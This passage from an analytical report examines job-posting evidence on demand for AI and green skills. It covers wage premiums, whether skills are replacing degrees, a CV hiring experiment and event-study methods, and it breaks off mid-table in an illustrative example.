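Demand is highest in technical work, but several other office occupations now have substantial shares. The Decoder reports these UK figures for the end of June 2026 from Indeed's data.

| Type of work | Postings that mention AI |
|---|---|
| Data and analytics | 48.8% |
| Software development | 46.7% |
| IT systems | 30.7% |
| Scientific research | 28.1% |
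| Marketing | 26.2% |
| Media and communications | 22.4% |
| Banking and finance | 16.9% |
| Driving, cleaning, care, beauty | under 1% each |

The spread has been fast in the US. During 2025 the share rose from 8.4 to 14.9 percent in marketing and from 4.4 to 8.8 percent in human resources, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The narrower AI Index measure also rose between 2024 and 2025, from 7.8 to 13.2 percent in the US information sector, which includes software and media companies, and from 3.3 to 5.3 percent in finance and insurance. It nearly doubled in real estate and in wholesale trade, to about 2 percent in each.

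Outside technical work, mentions of AI are less likely to be requests for a skill. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 95 percent of US food preparation postings that mentioned AI did so because of recruiting tools, as did around 70 percent of those for nurses and medical technicians. In driving, nearly half of AI mentions concerned software that matches lorries with loads. In marketing and management, however, more than 60 percent involved using or building AI.

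Even a genuine request for AI skills need not mean a new job. UK marketing postings that mention AI are at 341 on an index where the pre-pandemic level is 100, while all marketing postings are at 52. Since 26.2 percent of marketing postings now mention AI, these figures imply that for every 100 marketing postings before the pandemic, about 4 of which mentioned AI, there are now 52, about 14 of which do. Indeed Hiring Lab interprets such figures as employers changing what they want from the people they do hire. That may be right, but the same shift would appear if employers only added "familiarity with AI tools" to postings for otherwise unchanged jobs. The figures also don't show why total postings fell by about half.

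A few employers account for most of the demand. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* found that 1 percent of companies posted 90 percent of AI-related jobs, while 95 percent posted none. Demand also varies by place. In 2025, AI skills appeared in 6.2 percent of postings in Washington, D.C., 4.3 percent in California and 1.7 percent in Ohio. California, Texas and New York together had about a third of all US AI postings. A college in Columbus that relied on the national share would overestimate local employers' advertised demand by half.

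Job postings that ask for AI skills usually ask for other skills too. Of the nearly one million AI postings in the United States in 2025, about a quarter asked for the programming language Python, about a quarter for computer science, and 15 percent for project management. Some of the fastest growth over the past decade was in skills for running large systems, such as Amazon's cloud services and workflow management. In the US part of the OECD's 14-country study, AI employers of all kinds also wanted social and emotional skills. The firms with the most AI postings were more likely to want technical experts who could lead, innovate and solve problems.

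The names of particular tools change much faster than companion skills such as Python, which has been near the top for a decade. Between 2024 and 2025, ChatGPT, chatbots and conversational AI each appeared in more postings, but they lost share to agents among the skills that Stanford HAI tracks in that group. In Australia, mentions of Anthropic's Claude rose by 274 percent in one quarter of 2026. Designing a two-year course around one quarter's most popular product would be a considerable risk.

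### What counts as a green job

Estimates of green work vary even more than estimates of AI work. Bassanini, Garnero and Puymoyen found that about 20 percent of workers in OECD countries were in "green-driven" occupations between 2015 and 2019. But only 14 percent of these workers, or 2.8 percent of the workforce, were in new or emerging occupations. The rest were in existing occupations whose skills were changing or that provided services green activities would need.

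*Do We Have Enough Workers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) defines green jobs using a list of 61 US occupations from O\*NET. The list includes wind turbine technicians and solar installers. It also includes construction labourers and bus drivers, on the grounds that green investment increases demand for them, so a driver of a diesel bus counts as having a green job.

Job postings let researchers distinguish between jobs within the same occupation. Saussay, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging skills and wage gaps in the low-carbon transition*, give the example of car mechanics, an official occupation that includes both people who repair petrol engines and people who repair electric cars. The team, which includes a Lightcast employee, looked for jobs that directly help to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and left out other environmental work, such as water treatment and recycling.

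They began with the more than 16,000 skills in Lightcast's taxonomy and identified 389 as low-carbon. They did this with software, not by hand, measuring how close each skill was in meaning to three existing sets of descriptions: O\*NET's green tasks, the patent categories for climate technology and a list of low-carbon transport products. Of about 200 million US postings from 2010 to 2019, 1.8 million, or just under 1 percent, included at least one of these skills.

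The method reduces the researchers' discretion but does not remove it, because they still had to choose the three sets of descriptions, and any bias in those descriptions affects the results.

In *Returns to Green Tasks in Europe*, Cass, Frattini and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to read European job postings and counted a posting as green if it listed at least one green task. The share of green postings rose from 2.6 percent in 2018 to 3.6 percent in 2023, according to their policy summary of the same name.

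| What the researchers count | Who counts it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in occupations that the green transition creates, changes or expands | Bassanini and colleagues | About 20% in the OECD, 2015–2019 |
| Workers in 61 green occupations | Bahar and Wright | Roughly 7% in the US, 2024 |
| Postings with a green task | Cass and colleagues | 3.6% in Europe, 2023 |
| Postings with a low-carbon skill | Saussay and colleagues | About 1% in the US, 2010–2019 |

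Only the last two rows describe postings, and they use different methods, so the table can't be used to measure how far Europe is ahead of the United States. But the European figures use the same method in both years, and they show a rise of more than a third.

### What low-carbon jobs ask for and pay

Both the US and the European study found that green work was more common in low-skilled occupations than in high-skilled ones, although in Europe it was growing fastest in high-skilled occupations. A training programme for the low-carbon economy therefore has to serve roofers and electricians as well as engineers.

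Saussay and colleagues found that low-carbon postings tend to list more skills, and a wider variety of them, than other postings in the same occupation and even the same firm. Technical and managerial skills mattered most across all low-carbon jobs, and some also required more social, computing and cognitive skills. An earlier comparison by the same team found that in the United Kingdom, too, low-carbon vacancies were more demanding in every major type of skill, according to JPI Climate's *Who's fit for the low-carbon transition?* (2022).

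This finding matters for retraining because comparing whole occupations would miss it. An ordinary electrician and one who installs solar panels share an occupation code, so O\*NET would show no skill gap between them. The postings do show a gap, and its content varies by occupation. Workers in some occupations need to deepen their core skills, while those in others need to add new ones, so a general course in "green skills" would suit few of them.

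The extra skills do not bring much extra pay. When Saussay and colleagues compared jobs in similar occupations at the same firm, they found a positive wage premium for low-carbon work, but it was modest and declined over the decade. Comparing postings within firms makes a large difference because firms that advertise low-carbon jobs may also pay more for other jobs. Suppose solar companies advertise $27 an hour for electricians and other companies $25, a gap of 8 percent. If solar companies also pay their receptionists 5 percent more, then about 5 percentage points of the gap reflect higher pay across the company, and only about 3 reflect the solar work.

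Curtis and Marinescu (2023) reported a larger premium in US solar and wind job postings. According to Saussay and colleagues, the study searched job titles, occupations, skills and firm names, so it could count any job at a clean energy company as green, as a top-down definition does. The result shows what renewable energy companies offer, which a town competing for a wind farm might want to know, but a worker deciding whether to learn to install turbines needs the comparison within firms.

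The European results are similar. Green postings offered 5.5 percent higher pay than comparable postings in the same occupation. Differences between firms explained roughly half of this premium and more complex skills about a tenth, which left around 2 percent for the green tasks themselves. Europe had ambitious climate policies in those years, so a lack of government support probably does not explain the small premium. In the US data, high-carbon jobs carried a high premium. Based on advertised pay, an oil worker has little financial reason to switch to a green job, even if retraining would succeed.

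Location is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Curtis and Marinescu found that renewable energy jobs tend to be near fossil fuel jobs, and Saussay and colleagues found the same for low-carbon jobs generally. But low-carbon postings were more common in wealthier areas, so new jobs may still appear some distance from the communities that lose old ones.

### Energy policy since 2025

The US postings described above end in 2019, before the largest recent changes in energy policy. In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act directed about $370 billion towards energy and climate investment. Clean energy employment grew by 142,000 jobs in 2023, more than twice as fast as US employment overall. In mid-2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which withdrew renewable energy tax credits that had about a decade left to run.

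Clean energy employment in the United States fell in 2025 after four years of growth. The country had 3.52 million clean energy jobs at the end of the year, nearly 37,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the environmental business group E2 described in *US clean energy jobs fell in 2025 for the first time* (Spector, 2026). These are counts of people at work, not of job postings.

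Policy probably affected which clean energy jobs disappeared, but it is less clear that it caused the total fall. Willis (2026) attributes the fall to the administration in the headline, *Trump policies prompt 37,000 lost clean energy jobs in US*. Some of the details support this. The tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025, and clean vehicles lost 2.4 percent of their jobs, the largest proportional fall. Grid batteries kept their credits, and employment in storage and grid modernisation grew by 3.2 percent. But Spector points out that energy employment as a whole also fell, and that clean energy lost jobs roughly in proportion to its size.

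The larger effect may be on jobs that were never created. E2 counted nearly 150 clean energy projects that companies cancelled or reduced in 2025, which had been expected to create about 85,000 jobs. Some of those jobs would have appeared in postings over the following years. Their loss doesn't show up in payroll figures. Developers' job forecasts can also be optimistic.

Demand for people who build and maintain the electricity network has grown. *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that, in the Energy Department's figures, transmission, distribution and storage were the only sectors to add jobs in 2025, partly because of new data centres. The *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) also attributes particularly severe shortages of electrical workers to data centres. AI is thus increasing demand for some of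 the trades that green investment needs. In Australia, data centre job advertisements rose by 79 percent in the year to October 2026, slightly more than the 73 percent rise in advertisements naming AI skills (Dynamic Business, *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*). An advertisement for an electrician at a data centre may mention neither AI skills nor green skills, so counts of either could miss it.

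### How the two kinds of demand differ

Demand for AI skills depends on new technology and on how well the companies that hire technical staff are doing. It fell in 2022 without any change in the law, and recovered after ChatGPT was released. Demand for green skills depends more on public policy and construction, because subsidies and tax credits determine which projects go ahead. It grew steadily in Europe while policy was supportive. In the United States, the trend now differs by technology, and jobs are declining in electric cars but growing in grid batteries.

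A college's AI course can become outdated because employers want a different tool, while a wind turbine course can stay up to date but lose its students' future employers when a tax credit ends. Training in electrical skills is safer than either, because homes, power networks and data centres all need these skills.

AI and green jobs also differ in their workers' level of education. Data scientists, cloud engineers and AI researchers led demand for AI skills in the Canadian study. Most people in those occupations have degrees, although British employers have become less likely to require one in AI postings. Green work is open to many more people without a degree. In Bahar and Wright's 61 occupations, 23 percent of US workers had a bachelor's degree in 2024, up from 16 percent in 2010, and 15 percent had not finished high school. Many of the trades do, however, require years of training and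 a licence.

### Demand is not the same as a shortage

A rising share of postings that ask for a skill shows that more employers want it relative to other things they ask for, but not that they have trouble finding it. Suppose AI postings in a region double from 20 to 40, while qualified applicants rise from 100 to 300. Demand has doubled, but hiring has become easier because employers now have 7.5 applicants per posting instead of 5.

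Indeed compared job postings with jobseekers' searches. PropertyCasualty360's *Hiring demand for AI skills outpaces candidate interest* (2026) reports that searches for AI roles made up less than 1 percent of US searches in early 2026, and that there were fewer searches than postings even when Indeed used the same keywords for both. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a marketing manager who uses AI every day will probably search for marketing jobs. The same article describes a market with fewer than one opening per unemployed person, in which companies can be selective.

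Pay is a better test, because employers who cannot find enough workers at the current wage should offer more, so wages for scarce skills should rise faster than other wages. Bahar and Wright applied this test to green work with US household survey data from 2010 to 2024. Green workers earned an average of $32.48 an hour in 2024, about 15 percent less than other workers, but the two groups also differed in education, age, sex, ethnicity and location. When Bahar and Wright compared similar workers, green workers earned about 2 percent more.

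That premium stayed between 1 and 4 percent for the whole period, with no upward trend, although green employment grew by 27 percent and other employment by 12 percent. Supply had apparently kept up with demand. Yet 86 percent of solar employers reported difficulty hiring in 2023, which can happen even when there are enough workers if employers offer too little.

A stable national average can conceal local or occupational shortages. The premium tended to grow more in states where green employment grew faster. The Energy Department reports that employment in electricity networks and storage rose in 2025, and that wages there rose faster than the national average. These increases are much stronger evidence of scarcity than a count of postings, but they concern a few trades in a year that Bahar and Wright's data do not cover.

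Shortages can also develop without any rise in demand. The share of US green workers aged 55 or over rose from 22 percent in 2010 to nearly 30 percent in 2024, and about 4.4 million of them are within ten years of the usual retirement age. Employers will have to replace many of these workers even if green employment stops growing, and training a new electrician takes years.

*Where Are Europe's Green Workers?* (Bahar, 2026) found no relative wage gains for green workers in official earnings data, although online job postings pointed to some tightening of the market. Advertised pay may be responding first, since employers can raise offers to new recruits before they raise everyone's wages. Or the postings may come from an unrepresentative group of employers. A planner who had only the postings would see signs of a shortage that the earnings data do not yet confirm.

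## Do employers now pay for skills instead of degrees?

When workers are scarce, employers may relax their requirements, as US hospitals did early in the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of postings for intensive-care and critical-care nurses that required a bachelor's degree fell from 35 to 23 percent. In what economists call skill-based hiring, employers choose workers for specific skills instead of requiring a degree. If employers now hire this way for AI jobs, some workers could get those jobs through short courses, and governments would have a reason to move money from universities to other kinds of training.

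### Eleven million British postings

*Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024) looks for skill-based hiring in about eleven million UK job postings from January 2018 to June 2024, using data from Lightcast. It identifies AI and green postings with lists of 157 AI skills and 259 green skills. The journal version (Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, 2025) reports the same main results.

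The team had three hypotheses:

- **Popularity:** more postings name AI and green skills over time, and fewer of those postings ask for formal qualifications.
- **Reward:** AI and green skills raise advertised pay, while degrees add less to pay in AI and green jobs than in other jobs.
- **Demand:** in occupations where employers most often ask for these skills, the wage premium for the skills is high and the premium for a degree is low.

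The results support the first hypothesis for AI but only half of it for green jobs. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of postings that listed an AI skill grew by 21 percent, and the share that listed a green skill grew by 67 percent. Over that period, the share of AI postings in which employers asked for a formal qualification fell from 36 to about 31 percent, a relative drop of roughly 15 percent. The share for green postings did not clearly fall.

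Even so, employers asked for qualifications far more often in AI jobs than elsewhere. Over the whole period, they did so in about 33 percent of AI postings, compared with 23 percent of green postings and 12 percent of postings in general.

### The wage equation

AI postings advertised about 75 percent more pay than the average posting. Much of that gap has nothing to do with AI skills, because AI jobs are more often in London, in well-paid industries and in professional work. Bone and colleagues used a regression to compare postings that are alike in these respects:

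log(*wage*ᵢ) = β₀ + β₁*skill*ᵢ + β₂*edu*ᵢ + β₃*exp*ᵢ + ηᵢ + εᵢ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the pay in posting *i*. On the right, β₀ is a starting level. *Skill* equals 1 if the posting names an AI skill and 0 if it does not, so β₁ is the AI wage premium. *Edu* is a set of similar markers for a technical qualification, a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a PhD, each compared with postings that ask for no qualification. *Exp* is the number of years' experience required. The term η adjusts for the year, 12 regions, 16 industries and nine broad occupational groups, and ε is the part of pay that the other terms do not explain. The equation accounts for only about a third of the variation in log pay.

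| What the posting asks for | Premium in log points | Premium in percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI skill | 23 | 26% |
| Green skill (separate regression) | 3 | 3% |
| Technical qualification | 8 | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 8 | 8% |
| Master's degree | 13 | 14% |
| PhD | 33 | 39% |

The published pay premiums of 23 percent for AI skills and 33 percent for a PhD are in log points rather than percentages. If a job that asks for neither an AI skill nor a degree pays £40,000, an otherwise similar job that asks for an AI skill pays about £50,300, and one that asks for a bachelor's degree pays about £43,300.

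Green skills bring little extra pay in this comparison, as in the US and European studies of low-carbon work. But the list of green skills ranges from nuclear core design to rubbish collection, so the small average premium may hide large differences between skills.

The team ran the regression separately for AI, green and other postings to find out whether degrees matter less in AI jobs. The table gives the premium for each qualification in log points.

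| Qualification | AI postings | AI postings, allowing for experience | Green postings, allowing for experience | Other postings, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | −14 | −11 | 14 | 8 |
| Bachelor's | −9 | −2 | 11 | 8 |
| Master's | 3 | 9 | 21 | 12 |
| PhD | 0 | 11 | 19 | 35 |

Employers advertised lower pay for AI jobs when they asked for a bachelor's degree than when they asked for no qualification. Bone and colleagues suggest that employers who leave out the degree want people with more skills than a degree provides. Seniority probably explains part of the gap. An employer who wants ten years' experience in machine learning may not care what the person studied, while employers hiring through graduate schemes ask for a degree and pay a starting salary. When the regression controls for experience, the penalty for a bachelor's degree nearly disappears and the premium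 for a PhD returns. The sample is also smaller, however, because many postings do not state the experience required.

The results for green jobs do not fit the second hypothesis well. According to the abstract, degree premiums are significantly lower in both AI and green roles, but in green jobs this is true only of PhDs. Bachelor's and master's degrees carried a higher premium in green postings than in others.

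The evidence for the third hypothesis, that shortages are driving up pay, is also mixed. In occupations where the share of postings naming an AI skill was one percentage point higher, the AI premium was about 10 log points higher. But growth in that share over the previous two years had no detectable effect on the premium, which should have risen where demand had recently grown if shortages were the cause. The first result may only mean that AI specialists, who are well paid, work in certain occupations.

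### How much the premium depends on the researchers' choices

A 2023 version of the same study gave a noticeably lower AI premium.

| | 2023 version | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| UK postings | About 1 million | About 11 million |
| Period | 2019–2022 | January 2018 to June 2024 |
| AI premium as published | 16% | 23% |
| Green premium | None | About 3% |

The difference between the two versions' estimates must come mainly from which postings the team used, how it defined AI skills or how it set up the regression. A rise in the value of AI skills cannot explain it, because the later version's yearly estimates for 2019 to 2022, the years that the first version covered, already range from 24 to 26 log points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error on each yearly estimate is only a few points.

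A UK study by Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues, cited in *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026), found a still lower premium of around 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills. All these studies found that jobs asking for AI skills advertise higher pay, but a government that used 23 percent to calculate the return on a training programme would be relying on one estimate from a wide range.

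The yearly figures also cast doubt on the idea that skills are replacing degrees. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI premium fell from 26 to 18 log points, while the premium for a master's degree rose from 5 to 16 and for a PhD from 23 to 41. In 2023, the last full year of data, an AI skill added barely more to advertised pay than a master's degree did. One year of change doesn't establish a trend, and the 2022 figures for degrees look unusual, but these changes are the opposite of what the study's title suggests.

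### Why the comparison may favour skills

In the 2023 version, the team acknowledged that it had no causal identification, meaning that nothing in the design separates the effect of an AI skill from other differences between jobs that ask for one and jobs that do not. Only about 38 percent of postings in that version stated pay, and the share in the later version is almost the same. The later version's main regression is limited to postings that also state the years of experience required. That leaves 899,160 postings, about 8 percent of the total, and only about 5,500 of them name an AI skill.

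Both versions control for occupation using only nine broad groups. The group of professional occupations includes nurses, teachers and software engineers. Suppose it contains 100 postings for software engineers at £55,000, of which 20 name an AI skill, and 100 for nurses at £38,000, of which none do. The AI postings pay £55,000 on average and the others about £45,600, which gives a premium of 21 percent even though AI skills add nothing to pay in either occupation.

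Adjusting for industry should reduce this error, but recruitment agencies make the adjustment less effective. Agencies fall under administration and support services, which accounts for 52 percent of the postings with a known industry. If agencies advertise both the nursing job and the engineering job, the regression treats both jobs as being in the same industry.

Bone and colleagues also estimated the premium within 26 narrower occupational groups and found that it was clearly positive in half of them. It was 18 log points for professionals in science, research, engineering and technology, and close to zero for health professionals. These groups are still broad, but the result suggests that differences between occupations, such as engineering and nursing, are unlikely to explain the whole premium. A US study by Alekseeva and colleagues (2021), cited by Castaneda and colleagues, found a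 premium among jobs with the same title, and also among jobs at the same firm.

Employers often want a degree without asking for one in the advertisement. In the British data, only 19 percent of postings for health professionals mentioned a bachelor's degree or higher, although doctors and newly trained nurses need one. The regression treats the other 81 percent as jobs with no degree requirement. This puts many well-paid graduate jobs in the comparison group, so the measured premium for a degree is probably too low. Postings for specialist jobs are less likely to leave out a required AI skill, so comparing the two premiums overstates the value of skills relative to degrees.

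### How degree mentions can fall when no employer changes its rules

The fall from 36 to 31 percent could also reflect a change in which jobs employers want AI skills for. Suppose there were 1,000 AI postings in 2018, 800 for specialists such as machine-learning engineers and 200 for jobs such as marketing. If employers asked for a qualification in 41 percent of the specialist postings (328) and 16 percent of the others (32), they asked for one in 360 postings, or 36 percent.

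By 2023, AI has spread to more kinds of work, and only 600 of every 1,000 AI postings are for specialists. If employers ask for qualifications as often as before in each kind of job, 246 of the specialist postings and 64 of the other 400 ask for them, or 310 in total. The share has fallen to 31 percent only because the mix of jobs has changed.

Part of the fall in degree mentions may reflect a change in the mix of AI jobs. Bone and colleagues corrected for changes in the mix of occupations when they measured the growth of AI demand, but they do not report the same correction for degree mentions. Repeating the degree calculation with the 2018 mix of AI jobs would show how much of the fall came from employers changing what they ask for.

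### An experiment with invented CVs

Job postings can show what employers ask for, but not how they choose between a candidate with AI skills and one with a better degree. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tested this choice in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* by varying the skills on invented CVs.

In August and September 2025, the researchers recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw 10 to 15 pairs of CVs for one job (office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer) and chose which candidate in each pair to interview. This gave 22,195 comparisons. For one CV in each pair, the researchers chose at random whether it mentioned no AI skills, listed AI skills without proof, or included an AI certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

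In some pairs, the two candidates were otherwise equally qualified. In others, the candidate who might have AI skills was older than the rival (about 60 versus about 32) or had less education.

If recruiters ignored AI skills, they would choose each of two otherwise equal candidates half the time. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, with large differences between jobs.

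| Job | Chance of interview with AI skills, equal candidates | Chance for an older candidate without AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–72% | 38% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 35% |
| Graphic designer | 50–62% | 30% |

AI skills helped older candidates considerably. Older software engineers and office assistants with an AI certificate from a company or university had a roughly 50 percent chance of being chosen, about the same as their younger rivals. Graphic designers gained least from AI skills. Among the recruiters who mentioned AI when explaining their choices, 44 percent of those hiring designers were negative about it, compared with 22 percent of those hiring software engineers.

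AI skills also made up for some or all of the disadvantage of a lower qualification. The largest gain was for office assistants without a degree, whose chance rose by up to 25 percentage points if they had a university certificate in AI. Stephany and colleagues conclude that formal certificates are particularly valuable to this group, but their estimates support this only weakly. In the regression for these candidates, the coefficient was 1.02 for a university certificate and 0.93 for AI skills listed without proof, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Certificates from LinkedIn and from companies had smaller effects than skills listed without proof. On this evidence, an office assistant would have little reason to pay for a certificate.

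The random assignment is a major advantage over the postings, because motivation or family background cannot explain why CVs with AI skills did better. But when the candidates were otherwise equal, the CV without AI skills had no other skill or certificate in their place, so some of the gain might come from listing something extra, whatever it was. Some CVs without AI skills did list a different certificate, such as one in project management, but only in pairs where the candidate with AI skills was older, less educated or a woman competing with a man.

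The older candidates were also unusual in having about as many years of relevant experience as the younger ones, whereas many real applicants aged 60 have far more. The recruiters were making hypothetical choices that had no consequences for them. Stephany and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* by Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, as evidence that the value of listing AI skills depends heavily on context. Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, funded the CV experiment through its AI Economy Institute.

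Policymakers should be careful about adding up the individual gains. Recruiters had to interview exactly one candidate from each pair, so whenever a candidate got an interview because of AI skills, the other candidate missed out. If a city trained all its jobseekers to use AI, they could not all become 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to get an interview. The training might still make them more productive or lead employers to create jobs, but the experiment did not measure either.

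The value of AI skills on a CV also depends on how often the recruiter uses AI. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose the software engineer with AI skills nearly 75 percent of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose the candidate with AI skills around 50 to 55 percent of the time for all three jobs. A new AI certificate may therefore help a jobseeker at one firm and make no difference at another.

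### Remote work, parental leave and other rewards

Employers can compete for scarce workers with better conditions as well as pay. Castaneda and colleagues searched about ten million US postings from 2018 to 2025 for keywords related to six rewards: remote work, parental leave, health and well-being programmes, an inclusive workplace, paid leave and help with tuition fees. They checked samples by hand.

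AI postings were more likely than other postings to offer remote work and parental leave and to describe an inclusive workplace. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for education, experience, industry, state, pay and occupation, although the difference in remote work shrank noticeably once they included occupation. Overall, AI postings were no more likely to offer paid leave or tuition assistance.

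The researchers suggest that employers prefer rewards that cost little. Advertising an inclusive workplace costs nothing, and remote work can save a small firm money on office space. Parental leave does not fit this explanation, because it is expensive. Postings also do not reliably show which benefits workers get. In 2026, 77 percent of US civilian workers had access to paid vacation, so an employer may leave it out of a posting because applicants already expect it.

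Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to offer remote work, parental leave and well-being programmes in their AI postings than in their other postings. For companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, the only difference was in descriptions of an inclusive workplace. These companies may already offer the same benefits to everyone.

The AI wage premium in the US data rose from about 15–20 percent before late 2022 to almost 30 percent by the end of 2025, and most at small and medium-sized firms. The US premium is not directly comparable with the British one, because the US pay regression does not control for occupation, so it compares AI engineers with everyone else in the same industry, including receptionists and drivers.

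A study by Cullen and colleagues, cited by Castaneda and colleagues, found that US technology workers would accept a 25 percent pay cut on average for a remote or partly remote job. For these workers, that option would be worth about as much as the AI wage premium. Since 2022, AI postings that offer remote work have tended to carry a smaller wage premium at firms of all sizes, which suggests that some employers offer remote work instead of higher pay.

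The finding on tuition matters most for training policy. If employers planned to recruit people without AI skills and train them, one might expect AI postings to offer help with tuition more often than other postings. This was true only at large firms. Many employers seem to want people who already have the skills, although they may also train staff in ways the postings do not mention.

### Who gets the job when the degree requirement goes

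To learn whether skill-based hiring helps more people without degrees get jobs, researchers have to track who is hired. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) is a US study by the Burning Glass Institute (a non-profit research organisation) and Harvard Business School. It examined 11,300 roles for which large firms had dropped a degree requirement in 2014 or later. A role here means one occupation at one employer, such as an analyst at a particular bank. The study used online career histories from a database of 65 million workers to compare the people hired before and after the change.

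In roles that dropped a degree requirement, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6 percent of roles had dropped the requirement, so the researchers estimated that the change led to about 97,000 extra hires of people without degrees in 2023, or roughly 1 in 800 of that year's 77 million hires.

Firms varied widely around this average. At 37 percent of them, hiring of people without degrees rose by nearly a fifth and stayed higher. Another 45 percent dropped the degree requirement but hired much the same kinds of people as before. At the remaining 18 percent, early gains later disappeared. Technology firms, including Amazon and Oracle, were over-represented in the group whose hiring barely changed, so AI employers may not lead the move away from degrees.

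Sigelman and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that hiring managers compare applicants with one another rather than with the advertisement. If Tarn Valley Foods stops asking for a degree and receives applications from ten graduates and two non-graduates, the manager may still use the degree to draw up a shortlist.

Comparing hires before and after the change could overstate or understate its effect. Employers often drop degree requirements when graduates are hard to find, and they might have hired more non-graduates in those years anyway, which would make the 3.5-point figure too high. But people without degrees may be less likely to post a career history online, so the data could miss some of the workers who benefited.

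The share of AI postings that ask for a qualification fell by 5 percentage points. Suppose, as a rough guide, that British employers did drop the requirement in 5 of every 100 AI jobs, and that each of those jobs became 3.5 percentage points more likely to go to someone without a degree, as at the US firms. Employers would then hire about 2 more non-graduates for every 1,000 AI jobs filled.

*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a newer US study of how employers use non-degree credentials such as professional certificates, also finds a small effect. According to BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*, the study covered more than 1,000 major employers, and dropping degree requirements was associated with a rise of only 2 percentage points in the share of hires who held such credentials. This figure is lower than the earlier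 study's 3.5, but that does not mean progress has slowed, because graduates can also hold certificates and so the two studies measure different things.

The study also found little relationship between listing a credential as preferred in a posting and hiring people who have it, according to HCAMag's *Credential fluency emerges as key hiring edge in skills-first era*. The employers who did hire more people with credentials had linked particular certificates to the skills they needed, built them into their recruitment software and trained their recruiters to recognise them. A college that chose its certificates by how often postings list them could therefore pick ones that do little to help its students get hired. It would be better to ask local employers which certificates their recent recruits held.

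In a 2026 survey of 2,000 US employers by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, which BestColleges cites, 23 percent had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years and another 20 percent were doing so. The evidence on hires suggests that removing degree requirements will help non-graduates much less than readers might expect from these figures, unless employers also change how they select people.

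Sigelman and colleagues found that non-graduates' pay rose by 25 percent on average when they moved into a role that had previously required a degree. At the firms that made lasting changes, non-graduates were also 10 percentage points more likely than graduates to stay for two years. But employers selected these workers from many applicants, so the results do not show what would happen if employers hired far more non-graduates.

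### What training the evidence supports

Bone and colleagues recommend that governments and employers make more use of apprenticeships, on-the-job training, vocational education, online courses, bootcamps and short certificates. They argue that relying on higher education alone would exclude many working-age adults, though they do not propose abandoning it. They also want employers to focus more on skills and less on formal qualifications, and cite the State of Maryland and IBM as examples of employers that have removed degree requirements from many jobs.

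The evidence supports teaching AI skills more strongly than it supports any particular way of teaching them. Employers advertise higher pay for jobs that need these skills, and the CV experiment suggests that recruiters value them. But job postings don't show how the people hired learned their skills. An employer who asks for machine learning without mentioning a degree may still hire someone who studied it at university. Finding out whether short courses raise pay would require data on the people who take them.

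AI postings list 15 or 16 skills on average, compared with about five in postings generally, which is a further reason for caution about very short courses. The AI premium was higher when Bone and colleagues counted only postings with two or more AI skills. A weekend course in writing instructions for a chatbot might let someone list one of those skills, but it would not prepare them for most of the jobs used to calculate the 23 percent figure.

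Among the recommended formats, apprenticeships and on-the-job training fit the evidence best because they provide experience as well as skills. Each extra year of required experience was associated with about 2 log points higher pay in AI postings, compared with 1 in other postings. The evidence gives much weaker support for young people choosing a bootcamp over a degree. The AI jobs that paid well without asking for a degree may have been meant for experienced workers, and about a third of AI postings still asked for a formal qualification. Adding machine learning to existing statistics or business degrees would teach students the skill without relying on employers to overlook a missing degree.

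## Has AI reduced the number of jobs advertised?

In the decade before ChatGPT, AI had no measurable effect on overall demand for workers in the United States. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied online job postings from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs. But across whole occupations and industries, the team found no detectable effect of AI exposure on employment or wages.

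The AI of those years mainly made predictions, such as which card payments might be fraudulent. It could not draft a contract or write a program on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could attempt both, so the earlier result is a poor guide to what followed.

Since 2022, US postings for occupations with high AI exposure have fallen relative to other postings. Three research teams have studied this fall using data from the same company, Lightcast, but disagree about how much of it AI caused.

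### How an event study works

An event study compares two groups, period by period, before and after an event. For job postings, a typical equation is:

log(*postings*ₒₜ) = αₒ + δₜ + Σₖ βₖ (*exposure*ₒ × *period*ₖ) + εₒₜ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the number of postings for occupation *o* in quarter *t*. The occupation effect, αₒ, accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as there always being more postings for nurses than for judges. The period effect, δₜ, accounts for anything that affects postings in all occupations together, such as a recession. *Exposure* equals 1 for highly exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, although some studies use the exposure score itself. *Period*ₖ equals 1 in quarter *k* and 0 in every other quarter, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

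The researcher is interested in βₖ, the gap between the two groups in quarter *k* compared with the gap in a reference quarter. The reference is usually the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release, and β for that quarter is zero by definition.

Here is an invented example with one exposed occupation, translators, and one unexposed occupation, roofers.

| Postings | Early 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | Late 2024 |
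|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Translators, version A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
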